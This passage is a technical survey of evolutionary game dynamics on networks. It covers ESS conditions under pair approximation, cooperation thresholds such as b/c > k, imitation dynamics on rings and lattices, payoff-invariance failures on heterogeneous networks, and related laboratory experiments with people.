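- imitation: (k² + 2k − 3)a + 3b > (k² + k − 3)c + (k + 3)d

In an infinite well-mixed population, b and d matter only if a = c, but on a network they always matter. This is because mutants soon form clusters, and residents at the edge of a cluster meet mutants regularly. As k grows, all three conditions approach a > c.

We can also derive the conditions without the replicator equation. If we know one neighbour of a rare B user, then on average one of the other k − 1 neighbours also uses B. We can therefore picture the mutants as a line of B users in a population of A users. The B user at the tip has one B neighbour and earns (k − 1)c + d. Each A user next to it earns (k − 1)a + b. Under birth-death updating, A is an ESS if the A user earns more, because the line then tends to shrink.

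Under death-birth updating, individuals one step further away matter too. The line grows if an A user next to the tip dies and the tip wins the vacancy against k − 1 other A users, who earn ka each. It shrinks if the tip dies and one of its A neighbours wins the place instead of the next B user in the line, who earns (k − 2)c + 2d. Under weak selection, shrinking is more likely if

(k − 1)a + b − (k − 2)c − 2d > (k − 1)((k − 1)c + d − ka),

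which rearranges to the death-birth condition.

Two games with k = 3 show how far these conditions can differ from Nash's. In the first, A users earn 1 against A and 3 against B, while B users earn 2 and 0. A is not a Nash equilibrium, because B earns more against it. But A is an ESS under all three update rules, because a B mutant gives each A neighbour 3 and gets only 2 in return. In the second game, A users earn 2 against A and 0 against B, while B users earn 1 and 3. A is a strict equilibrium, but B mutants can invade under all three rules, because they give their A neighbours nothing and earn 3 from each other.

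### Where the approximation holds

Pair approximation is exact only on an infinite tree, which has no loops of links. On other networks, two neighbours of the same individual may be linked to each other or share another neighbour, so their strategies are not independent. The error tends to be larger when the loops are shorter.

Ohtsuki and Nowak tested the ESS conditions in simulations with 10,000 individuals and w = 0.01. They changed 100 random residents into mutants and counted the mutants after five generations, averaging over 10,000 runs for each setting. On random networks with three to six neighbours each, where short loops are rare, the predictions agreed well with the results. On regular lattices the quality of the prediction depended on the shortest loop:

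| Neighbours in the lattice | Links in the shortest loop | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | very good |
| 4 | 4 | fairly good |
| 6 | 3 | poor |

In their review *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) list three requirements of pair approximation: an infinite population, equal numbers of neighbours and no triangles. Exact solutions of public goods games on regular networks, for instance, include triangles, which pair approximation does not account for.

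The simple formulas also need weak selection, since otherwise x changes too fast for the neighbourhoods to reach their balance. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma under death-birth updating on a 100 × 100 lattice. With a selection strength of 0.01, the pattern resembles random drift and soon becomes uniform. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors persist in fluctuating clusters, and strong selection can produce lasting patterns that no altered payoff matrix describes. But the selection strength w cannot be too small either, because chance then outweighs selection in a finite population. Ohtsuki and Nowak found that the equation is a good approximation for a population of size N if Nw is much larger than 1.

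Networks with unequal numbers of neighbours are outside the derivation. In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma on such networks, the conditions b/c > k and b/c > k + 2 still worked when k stood for the average number of neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak therefore conjectured that their equation extends to many irregular networks, but could not prove it. (An exact theory for networks of any shape has since become available for weak selection.)

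### Cooperation in a finite network

For the donation game, Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, found an exact condition under weak selection that needs neither an infinite population nor the absence of triangles. Their network must be symmetric enough that any two individuals could trade places without changing its structure. If everyone has k neighbours and plays all of them, selection favours a cooperating mutant under death-birth updating when

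b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

"Favours" again means that the mutant's fixation probability is above 1/N. For large N, the right side approaches k, but in smaller populations cooperation needs a larger benefit. With k = 3, for example, b/c must exceed 3.4 in a population of 36 and 6 in a population of 10. With b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4, cooperation is favoured only in populations of more than 32. If N is at most 2k, no benefit is large enough for cooperation to be favoured.

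The proof uses inclusive fitness, which adds up an action's effects on everybody's reproduction, weighted by their relatedness to the actor. For a cooperator the sum is proportional to

- b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2) under death-birth updating
- −b − c(N − 1) under birth-death updating

The birth-death expression does not contain k. It is the same as for a well-mixed population in which nobody plays themselves, where N − 1 times a cooperator's payoff advantage over a defector is −b − c(N − 1). The two update rules give different results because different individuals lose when a cooperator's help lets a neighbour have more offspring. Under birth-death updating, those offspring displace the neighbour's neighbours, who include the cooperator and are on average more closely related to it than the neighbour is. Under death-birth updating, the offspring compete with the neighbours of those neighbours,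 who are not on average more closely related to the cooperator than the neighbour is.

Taylor, Day and Wild also simulated death-birth updating with k = 3 in populations of 6 to 20. They ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of population size and b/c, and the formula's predictions were accurate when cooperators did better than neutral mutants. The cost of cooperating was 0.1, so the formula does not require extremely weak selection. The formula assumes additive payoffs, as when cooperating has the same cost and gives the same benefit whatever the other player does. This assumption explains how the rule for the donation game can be exact on a lattice with triangles, where pair approximation predicts other games poorly.

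### Three strategies in a finite network

In a finite population, an ESS must resist both invasion and replacement by chance. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, extend this definition to three strategies on random regular networks with birth-death updating. They start with μ mutants of two types among residents of a third type. The residents' strategy is stable if residents have higher average fitness than either mutant type and each mutant type's fixation probability is below its initial share of the population.

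To find the fixation probabilities, they combine pair approximation with random noise of the kind that Traulsen and colleagues derived for well-mixed populations. For one type of mutant, with the payoffs a, b, c and d as above and A as the mutant, the replacement condition in a large population is

(k + 1)(a − c) + (2k − 1)(b − d) < 0.

This is the one-third law applied to the altered game: A must earn less than B when a third of the population uses A.

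Since both conditions contain k, a strategy can gain or lose stability when the number of neighbours crosses a critical value. Dubey and Chakraborty calculated these values for populations of 11 to 200 and every k from 3 to N − 1. They started with ten mutants, nine of one type and one of the other. In three games the results differed from those for an infinite well-mixed population:

| Game | Infinite well-mixed population | Network with few neighbours |
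|---|---|---|
| Coordination | every pure strategy is an ESS | only the strategy with the highest payoff against itself is stable |
| Rock-paper-scissors, with one strategy earning more against itself than the others do | no pure strategy is an ESS | that strategy is stable |
| Hawk-Dove-Bourgeois | Bourgeois is an ESS | Bourgeois is not stable |

A Bourgeois individual plays Hawk if it owns the disputed resource and Dove if it is the intruder. The strategies in the coordination game can represent social conventions, and Dubey and Chakraborty suggest that a cluster of dissenters could overturn an established convention if each person interacts with only a few others.

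None of the three results is a general rule for its type of game. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 2, stag hunting earns more against itself than hare hunting does, but under birth-death updating it fails the replacement condition for every k, while hare hunting is stable with three neighbours. With the usual payoffs for Bourgeois, in which each contestant is equally likely to be the owner and a fight costs more than the prize is worth, the added terms favour Bourgeois over both Hawk and Dove, so it meets both conditions for every k if the population is large and the mutants are few. The failure of Bourgeois must therefore depend on other payoffs or on the number of mutants, and ten mutants are most of the population at the smallest sizes in the study.

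A different problem is that the invasion condition compares average fitness across the whole network, whereas selection depends on who wins where the strategies meet. In the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4, clustered cooperators earn more on average than defectors when cooperators are rare, so universal defection fails the invasion condition. Yet under birth-death updating the share of cooperators falls, and their fixation probability is below the neutral value. The stability of rock-paper-scissors depends on the invasion condition, which determines the critical number of neighbours in that game. Ohtsuki and Nowak's birth-death condition, which compares payoffs at the edge of a cluster, is stricter in large populations for any mutant that earns more than the resident when the two meet.

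### A test with people

Laboratory experiments had mostly found that fixed networks do not help people cooperate. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analyses one in which 400 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma on square lattices, some with fixed neighbours and others with neighbours who changed after each round. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) noticed that most such experiments had used benefits too small for the theory to predict cooperation. One of them had b/c = 3 and four neighbours.

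They therefore placed people on a ring, linked each one to the nearest k others, and told everyone after each round what their neighbours had done and earned. Cooperating meant paying c = 10 points per neighbour to give each of them b points, and each person had to make the same choice for all neighbours. In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with k = 2 and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high and stable when people kept their positions, but declined when the experimenters shuffled the positions every round.

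The second experiment, with 1,163 people online, lasted 15 rounds and combined k = 2, 4 and 6 with b/c = 2, 4 and 6. Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game when b/c > k, and kept falling when b/c ≤ k. In the final round, it was significantly higher when b/c > k than when b/c = k. Cooperators formed clusters only when b/c > k. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators when b/c ≤ k, but not when b/c > k. The effect of b/c > k remained after Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c itself. Shuffling again made cooperation decline, even when b/c > k.

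The groups averaged about 24 people, small enough for the finite-size condition to matter. At that size, b/c must exceed about 2.2 for k = 2 and 5.5 for k = 4. All three treatments with b/c > k meet this condition, but the one with k = 4 and b/c = 6 does so only narrowly. People also sometimes switch strategy without a neighbour to copy, which breaks up clusters. When b/c > k, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1% of the time. In a version of the theory with mutation, such switching raises the threshold to 3.35 for k = 2 and 4.99 for k = 4.

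Two earlier experiments had satisfied b/c > k but did not find stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues point out that one ran each network only once, and that participants in the other did not know the payoffs and so may have experimented more.

The experiments support the threshold more strongly than the mechanism behind it. In the theory, individuals copy successful neighbours, but the participants played repeatedly with the same people and could think ahead or respond to what others did. When b/c > k, the benefit from one cooperating neighbour exceeds the cost of cooperating with all k neighbours. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore follow the same rule, as Rand and colleagues acknowledge. Reinforcement learning is another possible mechanism. In the simulations in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017), players who learn by reinforcement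 and have two neighbours each also cooperate more on fixed networks than on shuffled ones when b/c = 6, but not when b/c = 2.

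## Imitation on lattices: lasting states that are not Nash equilibria

Under weak selection, evolution on a network still follows a replicator equation, but with altered payoffs. The equation's stable rest points are Nash equilibria of the altered game. Under strong selection, there may be no such altered game. For example, when everyone copies whichever neighbour earns the most, the population can stop changing even though many members would gain by switching strategies.

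### A ring that freezes

Suppose that individuals stand in a ring and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of their two neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0.1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector 1.5. Everyone adds up the payoffs from both games:

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator's total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|
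| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Each individual then compares its total with those of its two neighbours and adopts the strategy of whichever of the three has the highest total.

The ring is at rest when it is arranged in alternating blocks of at least three cooperators and at least two defectors, whether individuals update together or one at a time. A cooperator at the edge of a block earns 1. Its defecting neighbour earns 1.6, but its cooperating neighbour earns 2, so it continues to cooperate. A defector at the edge earns 1.6, which is more than the 1 its cooperating neighbour earns, so it continues to defect. Everyone else has only neighbours with the same strategy as their own, so they have no other strategy to copy.

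No other mixed arrangement is a rest point. In a block of one or two cooperators, nobody earns 2, so they all switch to defecting. A lone defector earns 3, and its neighbours copy it. Even so, a ring of ten has 65 mixed rest points, and a ring of 100 has about 3 × 10¹⁸. Under the replicator equation, the same game has only two rest points, both uniform.

None of the mixed rest points is a Nash equilibrium. Defection is strictly dominant, so every cooperator would raise its payoff by defecting, from 2 to 3 inside a block and from 1 to 1.6 at the edge. If individuals chose best replies, all cooperators would defect. But individuals who copy see only what others earn in other places. In a ring of ten with one block of five cooperators and one of five defectors, the cooperators earn 1.6 on average and the defectors 0.76.

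### What mutations do to the frozen ring

Claim (d) of the folk theorem is that every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. On a ring, the smallest possible disturbance is a change of strategy by one individual. Its effect depends on where it happens:

| Who changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Defector deep inside a block | It earns 0 and switches back |
| Defector at the edge of a block of three or more | The edge moves by one place and stays there |
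| Cooperator at the edge of a block of four or more | The edge moves by one place and stays there |
| Cooperator deep inside a block | It earns 3 and its neighbours copy it, which leaves three defectors, or two if individuals update one at a time |

A new defector can do more damage if it cuts off one or two cooperators from the rest of their block, because these then switch too. But if every block of cooperators has at least eight members, a single mutation ultimately changes at most five individuals. The frozen state is therefore stable in the sense that a small disturbance stays small, but it is not asymptotically stable, because the population often fails to return to where it was. Claim (d) therefore fails on the ring, and a strictly dominated strategy can persist.

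Repeated mutations, however, can eliminate cooperation. A defector next to a cooperator earns at least 1.6, while that cooperator earns at most 1, so no defector copies a cooperator. A series of single mutations can shorten any block of cooperators to two, after which it disappears. To start a new block, three adjacent defectors must become cooperators at almost the same time. If mutations are rare enough, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at universal defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

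The frozen state also depends on the copying rule. Under proportional imitation, a cooperator at the edge sometimes compares itself with the defector and switches, while defectors still never switch to cooperation. If there is even one defector at the start, all cooperators therefore disappear, despite the local interaction.

### Comparing averages instead of the best

Economists have studied similar rings. Bergstrom and Stark, in *How Altruism Can Prevail in an Evolutionary Environment*, considered people along a circular road who copy successful neighbours. Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked (1996), in *Altruists, Egoists and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model*, proved results for a ring where altruists give 1 to each neighbour at a total cost of c, and egoists give nothing. Each individual chooses the strategy with the higher average payoff among itself and its two neighbours.

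If c is less than 1/2, blocks of at least three altruists separated by pairs of egoists do not change. But longer blocks of egoists now shrink, because the egoist at the edge earns 1 and the one behind it earns 0, an average of 1/2, while the altruist next to the edge earns 1 − c, which is more. A lone egoist turns into a block of three, which shrinks back to one, and the cycle repeats. (This alternation disappears if individuals update at random times.) Unless the altruists die out early, they therefore end up as at least 60% of the population on average. In a long ring with a random start, they almost certainly survive.

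Here rare mutations help the altruists. Three adjacent altruists can spread through a population of egoists, whereas eliminating all altruists takes a number of mutations proportional to the size of the ring. If the ring is large enough and mutations are rare, altruists make up at least 60% of the population almost all the time. If c exceeds 1/2, only universal egoism persists under mutations.

The copying rule, rather than the payoffs, explains why this looks like the opposite of the result for the first ring. If individuals in the game of Eshel and colleagues copied their best neighbour, an egoist at the edge would keep its strategy, because it earns 1 and the altruist next to it earns only 1 − c. Every individual would then change strategy in the same circumstances as in the first ring, and rare mutations would lead to universal egoism.

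*Altruism and Local Interaction* (Hedlund, 2012) studies a ring on which the benefits of altruism extend further than imitation does. When individuals occasionally experiment, altruism lasts only if the population is large relative to the reach of these benefits.

### Cooperators on a square lattice

In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992), Martin Nowak and Robert May made copying the best neighbour famous. Their individuals occupy the squares of a lattice and play against all eight surrounding neighbours and, in the main version, against themselves. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator, a defector earns b > 1 from each cooperator, and nobody earns anything from a defector. All individuals then switch at the same moment to the strategy of the highest scorer among themselves and their neighbours. (Cooperators and defectors do equally well against a defector here, but according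 to Szabó and Fáth, Nowak and May found the same behaviour when cooperators did slightly worse.)

In a well-mixed population, defectors would take over for every b > 1. On the lattice, totals are whole numbers for cooperators and multiples of b for defectors, so the behaviour changes abruptly at certain values of b:

| Value of b | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9/8 | A lone defector among cooperators stays alone |
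| 9/8 to 8/5 | A lone defector grows into a block of nine and shrinks back, over and over |
| 9/5 to 2 | Both strategies keep invading each other, and cooperators settle at about 32% from almost any mixed start |
| 2 to 3 | Rectangular blocks of cooperators at least three squares wide and long can survive |

The blocks in the last row survive for the same reason as those on the ring. A cooperator inside the block earns 9, which is more than the 3b that a defector earns along a straight side. Every cooperator at the edge of a three-by-three block is a neighbor of the one in the middle.

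When b is between 9/5 and 2, cooperators and defectors advance in different places. Along a straight front, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and plays itself, so it earns 6. A defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, which is less than 6, so cooperators advance. At the corner of a group of defectors, a defector has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b, which is more than 9, so defectors advance. If the simulation starts with a single defector in the middle, these invasions produce symmetrical, kaleidoscopic patterns.

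### The dispute over simultaneous updating

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that real societies have no clock that makes everyone update at once. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations on a 99 × 99 lattice, starting with one defector at the centre. With simultaneous updating, they got the same kaleidoscopic pattern. When at most one individual updated at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations.

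A calculation with b = 1.9 shows why the timing of updates matters. Along a straight front, cooperators earn 6 and defectors 5.7. If all individuals update together, the whole first row of defectors becomes cooperators. If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and earn 7.6, while the highest-earning cooperators in the new cooperator's neighbourhood earn only 7, so it switches back at its next update. The front no longer advances, but defectors at corners earn 9.5 and still spread.

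Huberman and Glance also had individuals update one at a time using old scores. More cooperation survived as the delay grew longer. They conceded that such delays may be realistic, but pointed out that the resulting behaviour still differs from that under simultaneous updating.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperation can persist even when individuals do not all update at the same time. They also found it on triangular and cubic lattices and among randomly placed individuals. Later simulations by Roca and colleagues, which compared synchronous and asynchronous updating on lattices with eight neighbours, support them for most games. The results were virtually identical under proportional imitation. When individuals copied their best neighbour, the results differed substantially only in a small range of games, which includes Huberman and Glance's game but consists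 mostly of Snowdrift games with a high temptation to defect.

Randomness in copying changes the results more than the timing does. In one widely used rule, a random individual compares its total payoff U with the total V of a random neighbour, and copies that neighbour with probability

1/(1 + exp((U − V)/K)).

The parameter K measures noise. If K is small, individuals almost always copy a neighbour who earns more and almost never one who earns less. With any positive K, every arrangement that contains both strategies can change. As in the Moran process, a finite population eventually becomes uniform, but on a large lattice both strategies can coexist for a very long time.

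Szabó and Fáth report that on a square lattice with four neighbours and K = 0.4, this coexistence ends at b ≈ 1.073, above which cooperators die out. Cooperation survives only when the temptation to defect is at most about 7% above the reward for cooperating, whereas Nowak and May's blocks can survive up to b = 3. The limit falls to b = 1 as K goes to zero or to infinity, so cooperators do best with a moderate amount of noise.

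### Fewer cooperators in the Snowdrift game

Hauert and Doebeli's simulations, published in 2004, showed that spatial structure can reduce cooperation, whereas many researchers had concluded from Nowak and May's work that it helps cooperation in general. The simulations used Snowdrift games in which cooperators earn 1 from each other and 2 − T from defectors, while defectors earn T from cooperators and nothing from each other, with T between 1 and 2. Under the replicator equation, the share of cooperators settles at 2 − T. On a square lattice with eight neighbours and proportional imitation, the share was higher than 2 − T only for T below about 1.15. It was lower for most larger values, and cooperators disappeared when T was high enough.

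This was surprising because the Snowdrift game is more favourable to cooperation than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hauert and Doebeli attributed the result to the game's payoffs, which they argued prevent cooperators from forming large, compact clusters. In EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of simulations, cooperators form compact clusters in the Prisoner's Dilemma and thin filaments in the Snowdrift game.

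Roca and colleagues doubted that the game itself was responsible. The two games meet where a cooperator earns as much against a defector as another defector would. At this boundary, universal defection is the only stable state in both, so there is no reason for clusters to behave completely differently on either side. But Nowak and May had players copy their best neighbour, while Hauert and Doebeli used proportional imitation. Timothy Killingback and Doebeli, who had earlier found that space helps cooperation in Hawk-Dove, also had players copy their best neighbour.

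Roca and colleagues therefore simulated both games under both rules and found that the apparent difference between the games came mainly from the copying rules. Under each rule, the lattice affected the two games similarly, helping cooperation when T was low but not when it was high. The threshold was about T = 1.7 when individuals copied their best neighbour and about 1.15 under proportional imitation. For comparison with one random neighbour, the weak-selection equation gives a threshold of 1.5 in Hauert and Doebeli's games.

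### Comparing games, lattices and rules

Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, had already made a systematic comparison and concluded that space often promotes cooperation, though only for a small range of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Roca and colleagues dispute his view that the copying rule hardly matters. Their own simulations cover all four types of game between cooperators and defectors, with 10,000 individuals and 100 runs for each set of payoffs. On lattices with eight neighbours, they found the following changes relative to the replicator equation:

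| Game | Proportional imitation | Copying the best neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | no noticeable change | no noticeable change |
| Stag Hunt | more cooperation | more cooperation |
| Snowdrift | mostly less cooperation | more cooperation in many games, less when T is high |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | little change | more cooperation in many games |

Roca and colleagues also simulated random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, to find out which feature of a lattice matters. A square lattice and a random network gave similar results with four neighbours, but the lattice had a much stronger effect than the random network with six or eight. Lattices with six or eight neighbours contain triangles, while the lattice with four does not. Rewiring some links at random while preserving most triangles hardly changed the outcome.

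Triangles help preserve local concentrations of cooperators that arise by chance in the initial arrangement. In a Stag Hunt, cooperation gives the higher payoff once enough others cooperate, so defectors around a dense cluster of cooperators switch to cooperation. In a Snowdrift game, defection gives the higher payoff when many others cooperate, so cooperators in such a cluster switch to defection. This explains why proportional imitation on a lattice has opposite effects in the two games. Triangles are not enough, though, if tightly connected groups have only a few links between them. Cooperation then fares about as it does on a square lattice without triangles.

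The starting state also matters more under some rules than others. Under proportional imitation, the outcome of a Stag Hunt depends on whether a third, half or two thirds of the population cooperate at the start. When individuals copy their best neighbour, the starting share of cooperators has almost no effect. For suitable payoffs, a three-by-two cluster of cooperators has a straight front long enough to advance, and the cluster can eventually take over the whole lattice. A large random starting population almost certainly contains such a cluster, even if cooperators are a minority. Other rules make fronts irregular, so one small cluster no longer decides the outcome.

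Roca and colleagues conclude that population structure has no general influence on cooperation. The most consistent result is that lattices with triangles promote cooperation in Stag Hunts, where universal cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is never a best reply, the survival of cooperation depends much more on the copying rule.

### Why no simple formula covers strong selection

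In a well-mixed population of 100 with two strategies, the number of cooperators fully describes the state, so there are 101 states. On a 10 × 10 lattice, the cooperators' positions also matter, and there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible arrangements. Under weak selection, one can avoid tracking them all by calculating a small correction to the case without selection. According to Wang and colleagues, the computation this requires grows only as a power of the population size, although published calculations have not gone far beyond 5,000 individuals. For stronger selection, exact analysis in general takes time that grows exponentially with population size, and it is feasible only on special networks, such as a star in which everyone is linked to one central individual.

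In 2015, Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Nowak proved that some basic questions about the probability that a mutant takes over a structured population have no efficient general algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. A formula as simple as b/c > k that answered these questions for every network and every strength of selection would provide such an algorithm, so such a formula probably does not exist. Their result does not rule out simple rules for particular networks, such as the ring, or for particular events, such as the advance of a straight front.

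Approximations are still possible, but they improve slowly. For the square lattice with four neighbours and K = 0.4, Szabó and Fáth compare simulations with calculations that treat small groups of squares exactly and approximate the links between them. Calculations with single squares predict, as for a well-mixed population, that cooperators die out for every b > 1. Calculations with 2 × 2 groups predict that cooperation collapses suddenly at a critical value of b, whereas in simulations it declines continuously to zero. With 3 × 3 groups, the predicted end of cooperation is at b ≈ 1.066, close to the simulated 1.073, but the predicted shape of the final decline is still wrong.

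## Networks with unequal numbers of neighbours: when adding a constant to payoffs matters

In most social networks, a few people have far more contacts than everyone else. If each person's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from all their contacts, adding 1 to the payoff from every encounter gives someone with 100 contacts an extra 100 and someone with two contacts an extra 2. In a well-mixed population or on a regular network, the added constant cancels out. On an irregular network, it helps whichever strategy the best-connected individuals use, so payoff invariance fails.

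### A Hawk with six neighbours and a Dove with two

Luthi and colleagues derive the effect for a form of proportional imitation that Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco had used. A random individual i looks at a random neighbour j. If j's total payoff Πⱼ is higher than i's total Πᵢ, then i copies j's strategy with probability

(Πⱼ − Πᵢ)/(d·max(kᵢ, kⱼ)).

Here kᵢ and kⱼ are the two individuals' degrees, or numbers of neighbours, and d is the difference between the largest and smallest entries of the payoff matrix. Now multiply every payoff by a positive number α and add β. The totals become αΠᵢ + βkᵢ and αΠⱼ + βkⱼ, and d becomes αd. The expression for the probability therefore changes by

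β(kⱼ − kᵢ)/(αd·max(kᵢ, kⱼ)).

Multiplication alone has no effect, since β is then zero.

For example, take a Hawk with six neighbours, four Hawks and two Doves. One of these Doves has only one other neighbour, also a Dove. With the usual payoffs (−1 and 2 for a Hawk, 0 and 1 for a Dove), the Hawk earns 4 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 0 and the Dove earns 0 + 1 = 1. The denominator is 3 × 6 = 18, and each unit added to the payoffs moves the comparison by 4/18 in the Hawk's favour:

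| Constant added | Hawk's total | Dove's total | Possible switch | Probability when one looks at the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | −1 | Hawk copies Dove | 5/18 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Hawk copies Dove | 1/18 |
| +1 | 6 | 3 | Dove copies Hawk | 3/18 |

All three versions of the game have the same Nash equilibrium, with half Hawks. Best replies on the network don't change either, because an individual with k neighbours receives the extra kβ whatever it plays. But the constant reverses the direction of copying, so populations playing two games with identical equilibria can develop differently on the same network.

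### The same game with three different constants

Luthi and colleagues simulated the effect on square lattices, random networks in which most individuals have close to four neighbours, and scale-free networks. Each network had 4,900 individuals with four neighbours on average. In a scale-free network, the share of individuals with k neighbours falls as a power of k, so a few hubs have very many links. They built these networks by adding individuals one at a time and giving each newcomer two links, which were more likely to go to individuals who already had many links.

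Before running the simulations, they changed the denominator of the copying rule. Under the original rule, a cooperator that earns nothing from defectors becomes less likely to switch as it gains defecting neighbours, because its higher degree enlarges the denominator. The new denominator is the largest possible amount by which j's total could exceed i's. In the example above, this changes the three probabilities to 36%, 10% and 17%, but copying still goes in the same directions.

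Half the individuals cooperated at the start. For each set of payoffs, Luthi and colleagues did 50 runs of 15,000 steps, each on a newly generated network, and averaged the results over the last 1,000 steps. In the Hawk-Dove game, where Doves count as cooperators, two Doves earned 1 each and two Hawks earned 0. When the two types met, the Hawk earned between 1 and 2 and the Dove between 0 and 1. The researchers then added 1 to every payoff or subtracted 1 from every payoff.

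With summed payoffs, the level of cooperation changed noticeably. Scale-free networks seemed to have less cooperation than lattices after the subtraction, and hardly more than random networks after the addition. The outcome on scale-free networks also varied widely from run to run, most of all after the addition. Many papers set one or two payoffs to 0 or 1 "without loss of generality". This is harmless in a well-mixed population, but on networks with unequal numbers of neighbours, when payoffs are summed, it can determine which network looks best for cooperation.

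### Summed, averaged and corrected payoffs

One remedy is to average payoffs over neighbours. Adding a constant β to every payoff then raises everyone's average by β, which cancels when players are compared. But averaging also removes any advantage from having many contacts, which Luthi and colleagues consider unrealistic for most social networks. They propose subtracting a baseline from each payoff before summing, namely the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself in a single encounter. In Hawk-Dove this is what a Dove gets against a Hawk, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt it is the payoff for mutual defection. If every payoff rises by β, so does the baseline, and the difference stays the same.

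| Payoffs | Does an added constant matter? | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma on scale-free networks |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | yes | highest |
| Summed after subtracting the baseline | no | intermediate |
| Averaged | no | lowest |

The last column describes games in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, a cooperator gets 0 against a defector, and the other two payoffs vary. The ranking holds over a considerable range of those two payoffs. On lattices, all three methods give the same result. Hawk-Dove simulations with half or twice as many individuals, or with 30% or 70% cooperators at the start, gave qualitatively similar results.

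The corrected payoffs make results comparable across versions of a game, but subtracting the lowest payoff in the matrix would do the same and can give the opposite result. In the example with six and two neighbours, the baseline of Luthi and colleagues is 0, so the Hawk copies the Dove. The lowest payoff is −1, and subtracting it is the same as adding 1, so the Dove copies the Hawk. Which baseline is right depends on what an encounter is worth to a player regardless of what the two players do in it, and this cannot be worked out from the Nash equilibria.

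### Why hubs can favour cooperation

Santos and Pacheco reported in 2005 that scale-free networks favour cooperation. Suppose that two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.5 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. A hub with 20 neighbours, half of them cooperators, at first earns 15 if it defects and 10 if it cooperates. As its neighbours copy it, its total falls towards zero if it defects and rises towards 20 if it cooperates. Luthi and colleagues found such clusters of cooperators around a central hub in their simulations.

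This mechanism needs summed payoffs and encounters with no participation cost. A defector whose only neighbour is a cooperating hub earns 1.5. With averaged payoffs, the hub earns at most 1, so it may copy that defector. The same happens with summed payoffs if each encounter has a participation cost of 1, which adds the constant −1 to both players' payoffs, because the hub then earns at most 0 and the defector 0.5. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* confirms that irregular networks promote cooperation when participation costs are low and lose this advantage when they are high.

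### An experiment with 1,229 students

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the prediction on people. They recruited 17- and 18-year-olds from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, and placed 625 on a square lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an irregular network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector got nothing. Each student played the same action against all neighbours in a given round.

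The students kept their positions for 51 rounds. Cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%, and the curves for the two networks were nearly identical. In another 59 rounds, the students' neighbours changed every time, and cooperation was low from the start. On the irregular network, students' level of cooperation was not significantly related to their number of neighbours.

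The students did not imitate success, and the payoff differences they saw did not predict what they did next. Many behaved as what Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call moody conditional cooperators. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had too. After defecting, they were less likely to cooperate, and their neighbours' behaviour had no clear effect. Some of the same researchers had predicted the result in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). In their model, a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators reaches the same level of cooperation on any network as in a well-mixed population.

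The experiment is strong evidence that people do not follow the copying rules used in the simulations. It is weaker evidence about summed payoffs, because the screens showed neighbours' payoffs per link. A hub looked no richer than anyone else, so nobody could have copied it for its high total. The experiment also used only one population per network, and the irregular network had few hubs. Rand and colleagues got their more favourable results on rings, where everyone had the same number of neighbours.

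Behaviour may also depend on which players have the most neighbours. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, people played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The experimenters first identified responders with a strong preference for fair offers. When these responders had the most neighbours, the proposers around them made fairer offers.

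### Tracing ancestors back through the network

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives an exact theory of weak selection on networks of any shape. It covers death-birth updating with payoffs averaged over neighbours. The theory allows links to have different weights, but here they are all equal.

Without selection, whoever fills a vacant place is the offspring of a random neighbour of that place. Traced backwards in time, an individual's ancestry is therefore a random walk on the network. The walks of two individuals i and j continue until they meet at a common ancestor. Let τᵢⱼ be the expected number of steps until then, if one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves at each step. This is the coalescence time. It is zero if i = j, and otherwise

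τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½(average of τ over i's neighbours and j) + ½(average of τ over i and j's neighbours).

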